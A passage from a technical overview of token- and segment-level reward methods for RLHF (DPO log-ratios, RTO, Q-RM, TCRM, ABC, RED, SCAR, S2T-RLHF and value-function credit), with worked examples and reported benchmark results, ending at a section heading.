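In the prompt-writing task, Yang and colleagues train the policy by raising the probability of each sampled token in proportion to its score, with a bonus for variety. The update for a token ignores the scores of later tokens, so it treats the token's score as a measure of everything that follows from choosing it, like Q. But the reward training fitted the scores as parts of a total or an average, and the method does not ensure that the same scores can serve both purposes.

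For summaries, human-written examples are available, so the policy learns to imitate them, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores. A token's weight is its score divided by the sum of all scores in the text. If "100" scored 0.9 and the other five words scored 0.3 each, its weight would be 0.375 and each other word's would be 0.125.

As the policy improves, it produces text unlike the samples the reward network was trained on. Yang and colleagues therefore retrain the network during the first half of policy training, every 1,000 steps in the prompt-writing task. Retraining helped in that task because the initial model could barely do it and its output changed a lot during training. In news summarization, retraining made almost no difference, raising the average of three ROUGE scores from 32.53 to 32.63. Each round of retraining also needs rankings of new samples. An automatic metric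 can provide these immediately, but if the method used human preferences, people would have to compare the new responses.

### Segments instead of single tokens

Two years later, some of the same researchers concluded in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) that single tokens are too small to judge. They point out that the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 includes fragments such as "Brit", "cod" and "redd". What a fragment contributes depends on the tokens after it, but the reward model has to score it without seeing them.

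They solve this by scoring short segments. A new segment starts wherever the entropy of the initial model's next-token predictions, a measure of its uncertainty, exceeds 1.75. They reason that a model can easily predict the rest of a phrase but not the start of the next one. In the boiling-water answer, the model would be unsure of the number and nearly certain of "degrees Celsius", so with a suitable cutoff "100 degrees Celsius" would form one segment. The reward model scores each segment, averages the scores, and learns from pairs of responses with the Bradley–Terry loss.

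During PPO, each token in a segment receives an equal share of the segment's reward. For example, if the segment "100 degrees Celsius" has a reward of 3, each word receives 1. This split doesn't identify which word earned the reward, but it gives PPO a signal at every step.

PPO also works better when rewards have a stable average and spread. With one reward per response, subtracting a fixed mean and dividing by a fixed standard deviation is enough. Segment rewards vary with their position in the response, so Yin and colleagues estimate the mean and standard deviation as functions of position. They measured the policies' length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. For Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, training with the segment method raised this rate from 18.9% to 31.1%. When they used a single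 mean and standard deviation for all segments, training instead lowered it to 17.3%.

Token-level rewards reached 27.8% in the same experiment. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, segment-level rewards won 34.0% of comparisons and token-level rewards won 27.2%. Token-level rewards did worse than ordinary whole-response rewards on two of the four quality measures for this model, although they mostly did better with two other models. Segment-level rewards had a smaller lead over token-level rewards with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, scoring 25.1% against 23.8% on AlpacaEval and 30.4% against 26.0% on Arena-Hard.

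Two further tests by Yin and colleagues help explain the gain. In the first, they used an ordinary reward model to score the segments. The policy's uncorrected win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 14.4% before training to 6.5%, and its answers shrank to less than half their original length. This fits Nikulkov's finding that the intermediate outputs of ordinary reward models are mostly noise. In the second, they used the segment model but gave PPO only its average score, at the end of the response. The results were slightly worse than when an ordinary reward model scored the whole response. So the segment model was no better at judging whole responses, and the gain depended on giving PPO a score for each segment.

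Yin and colleagues also tried a larger unit, giving one reward per sentence. The policy's answers became about 20% longer than with whole-response rewards, and its length-corrected win rate was lower. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen and colleagues argue that most researchers have made rewards denser without asking which unit of text is meaningful and keeps training stable. The segment experiments are one of the few direct comparisons of units, but their main results use a single entropy cutoff, and the models have at most 8 billion parameters.

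### Token rewards from a model trained with DPO

DPO offers a way to get token scores without designing a new reward model. Its derivation at the level of tokens, by Rafailov and colleagues, starts from the same objective as PPO, with a reward *r* for each token and a KL penalty. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the best achievable value from state *s*, with the penalty included, and let

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

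be the reward for a token plus the value of the text it leads to. (Rafailov and colleagues include the reference model's log probability in *Q*\*, which gives the same result.) At each state, the best policy chooses its probabilities to maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[Q^*(s,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right]$$

The solution has the same form as the one for whole responses, with *Q*\* in place of the reward:

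$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and inserting the definition of *Q*\* gives the formula for the log-ratio reward stated earlier:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

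The middle expression shows that this shaped reward is also an advantage. (Because *V*\* includes the KL penalty, the average of this advantage under the optimal policy is above zero, not exactly zero.)

The sum of the token scores over a response differs from the total reward only by a constant, as with any potential-based shaping. Here the constant is the value of the prompt. Inserting the sums into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss. DPO therefore fits the design above, with log-ratios as the token scores and a sum as the aggregation function. Unlike scores between 0 and 1, log-ratios can be negative, so an extra token doesn't automatically raise the total.

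In the boiling-water example, suppose β is 1, the reference model has the probabilities that the policy had earlier, and the answers have the same scores as before. Then *V*\* before the number is 1.51.

| Next token | Reference probability | *Q*\* | Log-ratio reward | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "100" | 0.6 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| "90" | 0.1 | −1 | −2.51 | 0.01 |
| Another number | 0.3 | −2 | −3.51 | 0.01 |

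"Degrees" and "Celsius" have a log-ratio of zero because both models always write them, so all the credit goes to the number. The log-ratios of "100" and "90" differ by 3, as do the two answers' scores. Assignments A and B from the previous section both lead to these log-ratios because they have the same optimal policy. Each family of equivalent token rewards has one log-ratio version, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can in principle represent any token reward function up to this equivalence.

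This result assumes an optimal policy. In practice, DPO trains on a limited number of pairs, and policies that fit them equally well may divide the credit differently, for instance by making "degrees" unlikely after "90".

### Reinforced Token Optimization

Once a DPO model can score tokens, its scores can guide PPO. Zhong and colleagues call this method Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). It works as follows:

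1. Train a model $\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}$ with DPO on the preference pairs, then freeze it.
2. Take a batch of prompts and sample one response to each from the current policy.
3. Compute a reward for every token from the log-ratio of the DPO model, and subtract the usual KL penalty.
4. Add a sequence-level reward at the last token.
5. Update the policy with PPO and return to step 2.

The reward in steps 3 and 4 is

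$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} \beta_3\, r_\phi(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{if } t < T \end{cases}$$

Suppose the DPO model has reached the ideal probabilities in the table. If the policy writes "90", it immediately receives a reward of −2.51 times β<sub>1</sub>. Under ordinary PPO, it would receive the learned reward two words later.

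Zhong and colleagues set β<sub>3</sub> to 1 and kept β<sub>1</sub> small to prevent the DPO reward from dominating. They found that the sequence-level reward stops responses from becoming extremely long or short. The model that provides this reward can be much smaller than the policy and the DPO model. In their main experiment it had 1 billion parameters, while the other two had 8 billion each.

The formula also shows why the sequence-level reward matters. Without it, if β<sub>1</sub> equals β<sub>2</sub>, the policy that maximizes the total reward is the DPO model itself, so PPO would only approach a model that already exists. If β<sub>1</sub> is larger than β<sub>2</sub>, the best policy moves further from the reference model in the same direction. PPO needs the information in the sequence-level reward to move the policy in a different direction.

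An experiment by Zhong and colleagues fits this analysis. They subtracted the total DPO reward from the last token's reward, so that the total equaled the ordinary sequence-level reward and the DPO scores served only as reward shaping. The policy performed about as well as with full RTO. It performed clearly worse when they instead moved all the rewards to the last token. The DPO model therefore seems to help mainly by giving feedback earlier, and its judgment of the whole response seems to add little.

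In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen and colleagues object that RTO inherits the limitations of DPO's preference model and complicates the training pipeline. The DPO model also stays frozen while it scores text from a policy that keeps changing, a problem Yang and colleagues tried to reduce by retraining.

### Line breaks and decisive numbers

*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the individual token scores, using the log-ratio rewards for a correct and an incorrect solution to a grade-school math problem. The DPO model gives large rewards to line breaks in both solutions and little credit or blame to decisive amounts such as "$7" and "$135".

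They offer two explanations. DPO uses the same probabilities to generate text and to measure reward, so a poorly trained policy can be confident about a wrong token. Dividing by the reference model's probability can also cause errors by producing extreme values.

The preference loss can correct such scores only to a limited extent. If both solutions contain four line breaks and each line break receives an extra reward of 1, the extra 4 points cancel in the comparison. In PPO, however, the policy receives the extra reward every time it writes a line break. The example doesn't show how common the problem is, and a high score for a line break isn't always a mistake. A line break may mark the point where a solution continues to another step instead of stopping, which can affect the outcome.

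### Q-RM

Chen and colleagues propose an alternative, the Q-function Reward Model (Q-RM). This separate network takes the text so far (*s*) and a candidate token (*a*) and returns a number *Z*(*s*, *a*), called a logit. It does not generate text and needs no reference model.

The theory begins by turning the logits into probabilities:

$$\phi(s,a) = \frac{e^{Z(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Z(s,a')}}$$

For an optimal φ\*, β log φ\* equals *Q*\* − *V*\*, much as in the derivation of DPO but without a reference model. Chen and colleagues average this quantity over the tokens of each response and put the averages into the Bradley–Terry model. Calculating the averages exactly would take a great deal of computation, because the denominator sums over the whole vocabulary at every position. For a 500-token response and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that means 25 million terms, and the network has to evaluate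 each candidate token separately.

They remove the sum in two steps. They first subtract the largest logit at each position, $z_t$, from all the logits there. The denominator's remaining contribution to the average is then between zero and the average entropy of φ\*. If φ\* almost always puts nearly all its probability on one token, its entropy is close to zero and the contribution disappears. They then replace what is left over, which includes the difference in average $z_t$ between the responses and a term for their lengths, with a fixed offset γ. The resulting model is

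$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} Z(s_t^w,a_t^w) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} Z(s_t^l,a_t^l)\right] - \gamma\right)$$

where *N* and *M* are the lengths of the two responses. In the experiments β is 0.2 and γ is 2, so the preferred response needs an average logit 10 points higher than the other's before the predicted preference reaches even 50%.

The evidence for near-zero entropy is indirect. Chen and colleagues measured an average of 0.078 on math solutions, but for the text predictions of Llama-2-70B-Chat, not for the trained Q-RM. Even when the average is low, the assumption can fail at the token that determines whether the answer is correct. With the probabilities from the boiling-water example, the entropy is about 0.9 at the number (counting all other numbers as one option) and zero at the other five words, so the average is only 0.15.

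The fixed offset is an approximation too. Chen and colleagues show that the difference in average $z_t$ varies from pair to pair, and they justify using a single value by its stable results. Once the offset is fixed, the loss closely resembles the averaging version of Yang and colleagues' method for two responses, except that the scores are unbounded and the preferred response must score higher by a margin. Chen and colleagues regard the main difference as theoretical, because their derivation interprets the logits as Q-values. But the final loss depends only on average logits for tokens that appear in the data, so it doesn't force the trained network's logits to be Q-values.

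The interpretation does affect how they use the scores. They standardize the logits across each batch and treat each one as an estimate of the value of everything that follows from its token. REINFORCE uses this number directly to scale the token's update. PPO subtracts a KL penalty and the output of a value function from it to get the advantage. Since neither algorithm adds up the scores of later tokens, a policy cannot inflate the credit for an early token by writing more text after it.

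### Results with Q-RM

Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy on GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and MATH (competition problems). The reward models started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Nine language models wrote the solutions for the preference pairs, and a correct solution counted as preferred to an incorrect one. The experiment therefore tests whether token scores can be learned from correctness rather than human preferences.

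The measure is Pass@1, the percentage of problems the policy solves in one attempt, averaged over the two sets. It was 45.33% before reinforcement learning.

| Source of reward | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model (one score per response) | 46.74 | 48.58 |
| DPO log-ratios | 48.03 | 47.55 |
| Yang and colleagues' method, with averaging | 48.53 | 47.08 |
| Q-RM | 52.59 | 53.28 |

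Q-RM beats the outcome reward model by 5.85 points with PPO and 4.70 with REINFORCE. The outcome reward model reached 50.25 with RLOO, a better-suited algorithm, which reduces Q-RM's lead to between 2.3 and 3.0 points. However, the RLOO policy was trained on four responses per prompt, while the policies in the table were trained on one.

Q-RM also outperformed a reward model trained on human labels for each step of a solution. On MATH, the best PPO policies reached 31.6% with Q-RM and 28.2% with the step-level model. Q-RM still outperformed DPO log-ratios and the outcome reward model when the reward model and the policy both had 8 billion parameters. Even so, Chen and colleagues recommend larger reward models because scoring tokens is harder than scoring responses, and they list Q-RM's dependence on a strong initial model as a limitation.

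Q-RM's advantage was weaker on instruction following. On AlpacaEval 2.0, REINFORCE with Q-RM had the highest win rate, 29.3%, compared with 26.4% for the outcome reward model. After correction for length, the lead was only 0.6 points, 27.1% against 26.5%. With PPO, Q-RM won 27.2% of comparisons and Yang and colleagues' method won 28.9%, which contradicts the abstract's claim that Q-RM consistently beats every baseline. The standard errors of the uncorrected win rates are about 1.4 points, so the order of these two methods is uncertain. On a reading comprehension task, Q-RM again had the highest average score, but its lead over the outcome reward model was no larger than the reported errors.

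On GSM8K, the outcome reward model and the DPO model were better than Q-RM at identifying the correct solution in a pair, but policies trained with them solved fewer problems. Accuracy on whole responses is therefore a poor guide to how useful a model's token scores will be. Chen and colleagues also compared the tokens that policies wrote before and after training with Q-RM. Training made low-scoring tokens rarer but hardly increased the number of high-scoring ones, so the scores seem to have worked mainly as penalties.

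### Predicting the final score at every token

Work in 2026 has moved toward token scores with an explicit meaning. Nikulkov's method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), trains the output at each token to predict the score that the finished response will receive. It keeps the Bradley–Terry loss at the last token and adds two terms for every response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ahead}} = \sum_{k<T} \big(r_k - \mathrm{sg}[r_T]\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \big(r_{k-1} - \mathrm{sg}[r_k]\big)^2$$

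Here $r_k$ is the output after token *k*, and sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as a fixed target. Without a fixed target, the final score would drift toward the poorer early predictions. The first term compares each output with the final score, and the second compares it with the next output. These are the two standard ways to train a value function, except that the target is the reward model's own final score.

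A token's credit is the change it causes in the reward model's output, $r_k - r_{k-1}$, and these changes add up to the final score. If the predictions are accurate, this change is the token's advantage under the models that wrote the training data, which may continue the text differently than the policy would.

Nikulkov compared three models trained on the same preference data: TCRM, an ordinary reward model, and a DPO-style model that scores tokens by log-ratios. The table gives each model's accuracy at choosing the better response from the whole text and from only the first half.

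| Starting model | Ordinary: whole / half | DPO-style: whole / half | TCRM: whole / half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% / 48.0% | 78.2% / 73.6% | 84.2% / 63.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% / 52.0% | 83.0% / 77.8% | 90.4% / 74.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% / 60.1% | 82.6% / 78.3% | 93.6% / 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% / 51.1% | 84.4% / 79.8% | 92.5% / 84.7% |

The DPO-style models carry information about partial responses, and with small Qwen models they carry more than TCRM does. But they are 6 to 11 points less accurate on whole responses than ordinary reward models, and unlike the other two methods, they hardly improve with size. This is a substantial weakness for methods such as RTO that take their token rewards from DPO, although RTO's separate sequence-level reward partly compensates for it.

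A reward model may be able to predict the winner from half a response because the style of the opening suggests which model wrote it, without finding the token that decided the outcome. ProcessBench is a more direct test, in which a model has to find the first wrong step in a math solution. A version of TCRM trained only on whether final answers were correct scored 44.9 out of 100, compared with 43.2 for a DPO-style model. A much larger model trained with step labels scored 78.3.

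Nikulkov also used TCRM in PPO as both the reward model and the value function. This saved memory and time, but the resulting policy was only as good as the one from the standard setup. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) report that better value functions make the policy improve faster on long tasks with a reward only at the end. They train the value function on existing data, adapt it with a small number of new samples, and use its estimates to compute an advantage for each token.

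## Dividing one score among the tokens of a response

A simpler approach scores the finished response with an ordinary reward model and then divides that score among the tokens. Three such methods, ABC, RED and SCAR, replace the single reward at the last token with a credit $c_t$ for each token or segment. Each can also mix these credits with the original reward, but the examples below use the credits alone and ignore the KL penalty. As before, the answer with 100 scores 2 and the answer with 90 scores −1.

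### Attention weights

To compute a score, the last layer of a reward model takes a weighted average of information from all the tokens. These attention weights are never negative, and they add up to 1. *Attention Based Credit* (ABC), the method of *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses them to divide the score:

$$c_t = \alpha_t\, r_\phi(x,y)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the weight on token *t* when the model computes the final score, averaged over the layer's parallel attention heads and rescaled to cover only the response. Suppose the weights are the same in both boiling-water answers:

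| | Water | boils | at | 100 or 90 | degrees | Celsius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Credit, answer with 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Credit, answer with 90 | −0.05 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The number gets the most credit or blame, but every token's share has the same sign as the total. This is a problem when a good response has a bad part. Suppose the policy writes "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius everywhere". The last word makes the sentence false, because water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and adding it reduces the score from 2 to 0.5. If half of the attention falls on "everywhere", that word still gets a credit of 0.25, the largest in the response. The ABC paper acknowledges this limitation and notes that a response with good and bad parts has a total closer to zero, so it has less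 influence on training.

Attention may also be a poor measure of contribution. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCAR* that earlier layers move information between tokens, so by the last layer the meaning of a sentence may be stored at its final punctuation mark. In their example, a film review that moves from criticism to praise, ABC gives substantial credit to the full stop and almost none to important words earlier in the sentence.

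The ABC paper argues that its rewards are a form of potential-based shaping, so the best policy stays the same. The total rewards do stay the same, but a potential can depend only on the text so far, while ABC's credits also depend on the text that follows. This can change which token PPO favors, because PPO evaluates each token by the rewards from that token onward. Suppose the policy has written the correct answer and can either stop, for a score of 2, or add "everywhere", for a score of 0.5. The end-of-sequence token has an attention weight of 0.1 in both cases, and "everywhere" has a weight of 0.5. From that point on, stopping earns 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, while adding the word earns 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.3. PPO would therefore favor "everywhere", although it lowers the total score by 1.5, because the loss appears as lower credit for words the policy had already written.

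The experiments compared ABC with the usual reward at the end and with an equal split of the reward among all tokens. The table gives the average reward during PPO training.

| Task | Policy | End reward | Equal split | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-J, 6B | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Single-turn dialogue | OpenLLaMA, 7B | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

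In dialogue, the equal split achieved most of ABC's gain without any information about which tokens mattered. When the researchers made the film reviews longer, training with the end reward often became unstable, while ABC and the equal split stayed stable. Much of the benefit on long responses may therefore come from giving rewards earlier, regardless of which tokens receive them. An AI judge preferred the ABC model's dialogue answers to the end-reward model's 69% of the time, but it didn't compare ABC with the equal split.

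### Changes in the reward model's output

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, short for reward redistribution, credit each token with the change it causes in the reward model's output:

$$c_t = r_\phi(x, y_{\le t}) - r_\phi(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

Suppose the output for the prompt alone is 0.3, and the later outputs are as follows:

| | Water | boils | at | 100 or 90 | degrees | Celsius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
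| Output, answer with 100 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Credit, answer with 100 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Output, answer with 90 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −1 |
| Credit, answer with 90 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The credits add up to 1.7 and −1.3, each 0.3 below the response's score. That 0.3 is the output for the prompt alone, which is the same for every response to that prompt, so subtracting it doesn't change which response scores higher.

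RED can give negative credit to a token in a good response. Each token's credit depends only on the text up to that token, so RED is potential-based shaping, with the reward model's scores for partial responses as the potential. Li and colleagues prove that such shaping leaves the true advantages unchanged, so RED would make no difference if PPO's value function were perfect. It can help only by compensating for a poor value function, in effect by supplying those scores as initial value estimates.

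The quality of those estimates is doubtful. In the example, "at" loses 0.6 points because the text breaks off there, and a reward model trained on complete responses has not been trained to score an unfinished sentence by how it is likely to continue. Nikulkov found that scores taken halfway through a response predict preferences at close to chance level, which suggests that this is a real problem. Zhang traces RED's idea to RUDDER, a 2019 method from general reinforcement learning that also credits each step with the change in a prediction. But RUDDER trains a model to predict the final return from partial histories, a step that RED skips and Nikulkov's TCRM restores.

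Li and colleagues tested how much the accuracy of token credits matters by adding random noise to them, then adjusting the last reward to keep the total the same. Even when the noise was as large as the normal variation among a response's credits, PPO did better with the noisy rewards than with a single reward at the end. This suggests that RED is robust, but it also means that better training results are weak evidence that the credits are accurate.

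In their main experiment, they trained models to answer questions from Nectar, a dataset of ranked chatbot responses. The table gives the reward model's average score for each policy's answers. The last two columns give each policy's percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses against the model before reinforcement learning, as judged by GPT-4.

| Starting model | Score: PPO | Score: PPO + ABC | Score: PPO + RED | GPT-4: PPO | GPT-4: PPO + RED |
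|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 1.5 | −0.4 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.2 | not tested | 4.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

RED always raised the reward model's score, but GPT-4's judgments showed a clear improvement only for the oldest model. For the other two, RED increased both wins and losses. ABC did worse than plain PPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, it also received lower reward scores than plain PPO, contrary to the results in its own paper. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights do not fully capture what the reward model rewards.

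### Shapley values

SCAR (Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards) measures how the score changes when parts of a response are missing. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are segments of the response, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences.

Let *v*(*S*) be the reward model's score when only the segments in a set *S* are present and blank spaces replace the others. With no segments, *v* is 0 by definition. If the response has *n* segments, which together form the set *N*, the credit for segment *i* is

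$$c_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The method starts with a blank response and adds the segments one at a time, repeating this for every possible order. A segment's credit is the average change in score when it is added.

Divide each boiling-water answer into three segments: A is "Water boils at", B is the number, and C is "degrees Celsius". Suppose the reward model gives these scores:

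| Segments present | Answer with 100 | Answer with 90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| A and C | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| B and C | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| A, B and C | 2 | −1 |

There are six orders in which to add the segments. For the answer with 100, they give these changes:

| Order | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
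| A, B, C | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| B, A, C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B, C, A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C, A, B | −0.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The number gets 1.5 of the 2 points. Shapley values are the only rule for dividing the score that has all four of the following properties. The credits always add up to the full score. Segments that contribute equally get equal credit. A segment that never changes the score gets none. When several scores are added together, a segment's credit for the total is the sum of its credits for each score.

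The same calculation for the answer with 90 gives −0.25 for "Water boils at", −0.45 for "90" and −0.3 for "degrees Celsius". The harmless words receive more than half of the negative credit because SCAR compares "90" with a blank rather than with "100". A sentence with no number already scores −0.6, so adding the wrong number lowers the score by only another 0.4. The policy also wouldn't write a blank there. Cao and colleagues say the ideal method would keep the chosen segments and let the policy fill in the rest, and they describe blanks as a practical approximation. They add that SCAR needs a reward model that can score incomplete text sensibly. A program that only checks the final answer to a math problem can't score incomplete text.

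SCAR's credits depend on later text, as ABC's do. Changing "90" to "100" raises the total by 3 points but raises the rewards from the number onward by only 2.55. The other 0.45 goes to "Water boils at", which comes before the number and so isn't counted when PPO evaluates it. Cao and colleagues prove that the totals, and therefore the best policy, stay the same, but their proof doesn't show that PPO gets the right signal for each token.

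Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of segments. Three segments have eight subsets, but 20 have more than a million. SCAR needs fewer scores because it uses larger segments for longer responses. It divides medium-length responses into phrases with a grammatical parser, and long ones into sentences. It also groups the segments and approximates the Shapley value with the Owen value, which requires testing fewer combinations. For example, to find the credit for "Celsius" within the group "degrees Celsius", it would keep or remove "Water boils at" as a block and never test "Water" without "boils". The number of scores then grows with the square of the number of segments instead of exponentially.

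Cao and colleagues tested SCAR with PPO on the same three kinds of task as in the ABC paper. The table gives the average reward on test prompts after training.

| Task | Policy | End reward | Equal split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Pythia, 1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue | OpenLLaMA, 7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

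AI judges also preferred SCAR, though by smaller margins. Its summaries won 61% of comparisons against those from end-reward training and 60% against those from ABC. Its dialogue responses won 56% and 55%. On summaries, assigning credit to phrases worked about as well as assigning it to tokens and took about a seventh of the computing time, although this comparison used only one run of each. The equal split lowered the dialogue reward here but raised it in the ABC experiments, which used the same base model and data source, so such results seem to depend heavily on the training setup.

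### Sentences first, then tokens

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen and colleagues never ask the reward model to score a response with parts missing. They first divide the score among the sentences as follows:

1. Replace each sentence with several variants, and record how much the score changes and how much the sentence's embedding changes. An embedding is a vector that represents meaning.
2. For each sentence *i*, fit a vector $v_i$ that predicts the change in score from the change in embedding. A longer vector means that the score reacts more strongly to the sentence.
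3. Find positive coefficients $b_i$ for which $b_i u_i = 1$, where $u_i = \sum_j (v_i \cdot v_j)\, b_j$. This condition comes from Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing gains among several parties.
4. Give sentence *i* the fraction $u_i / \sum_j u_j$ of the response's score.

A small neural network then assigns a positive number $a_t$ to each token. Within a sentence that has received the reward $R_s$, each token gets

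$$c_t = R_s\, \frac{a_t}{\sum_k a_k}$$

Suppose the policy writes "Water boils at 90 degrees Celsius. This is true at sea level", and the response scores −1.2. Let the first sentence's vector have length 2 and the second's length 1, and let the two be perpendicular. The coefficients are then 0.5 and 1, so *u* is 2 for the first sentence and 1 for the second. The first sentence receives two thirds of the score, −0.8, and the second receives −0.4. If the network gives "90" a value of 5 and each of the other five words in the first sentence a value of 1, "90" receives −0.4 and each of the others receives −0.08.

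Because all these fractions are positive, every token's share has the same sign as the whole response's score, just as in ABC. In this example, only the lengths of the vectors affect the split. Length doesn't distinguish a helpful sentence from a harmful one, so a harmful sentence could receive a large share of a positive score.

It is also unclear why the token weights should concentrate on decisive words. The network has no token labels and learns together with the policy, from a loss that Chen and colleagues write as minus the token's advantage times the log of its probability. For a good response, this loss falls when weight shifts to words that the policy already predicts with near certainty, such as "Celsius". The implementation limits how far the weights can change each token's advantage, which also limits the harm from bad weights.

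Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, with a 2-billion-parameter reward model. GPT-4o-mini then compared the full method's answers with those of five alternatives. The percentages do not add up to 100 because some comparisons were ties.

| Compared with | S2T-RLHF wins | S2T-RLHF loses |
|---|---|---|
| End reward only | 53% | 37% |
| ABC | 52% | 38% |
| SCAR | 48% | 43% |
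| Sentence credit only | 55% | 35% |
| Token credit only | 49% | 42% |

When a larger reward model was the judge, the lead over SCAR shrank to less than two points. In the last two rows, the full method had a smaller lead over token credit than over sentence credit, which doesn't support the idea that sentences are the best unit for quality, though the order was reversed with the reward-model judge. Sentence credit had a clearer advantage in stability, since training with token credit alone was more likely to become unstable early on at high learning rates.

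### The value function as a source of credit

PPO's value function *V* can also assign credit from a single score. The one-step error

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

measures how much better or worse things look after token *t*. Here $r_t$ is the reward at that token, and *V* is zero after the response ends. PPO usually combines these errors with a formula called generalized advantage estimation:

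$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

When λ is 0, a token's advantage is its own one-step error, so credit depends entirely on the value function. When λ is 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, and the advantage is the reward received from that point on, minus $V(s_t)$.

The table shows what each setting does to the answer with 90, using an accurate value function and one that always predicts 0.5. The accurate function's prediction falls from 0.5 to −1 at the number.

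| Value function | λ | Water | boils | at | 90 | degrees | Celsius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Always 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Accurate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Only the accurate value function with λ at 0 puts the blame on the number alone. With λ at 1, the three words before the mistake also receive blame, even when the value function is accurate. This extra blame averages out over many rollouts, since others with the same opening turn out well, but it makes each update noisier. With a poor value function, λ at 0 is the worst choice because all the blame goes to "Celsius". This may explain why Ahmadian and colleagues got lower rewards when PPO relied more on intermediate estimates.

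A value function is hard to train because each response provides only one outcome. Training minimizes the squared difference between $V(s_t)$ and the reward that followed, so every position in the answer with 90 has the same target, −1. The network needs many responses with different numbers and rewards to learn that the number affects the reward.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, found that value networks often estimated the expected reward poorly in mathematical reasoning. When the networks had to compare alternative next steps in a solution, they did barely better than random guessing, so PPO can't use such a network to determine which step to encourage.

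### Sampling continuations

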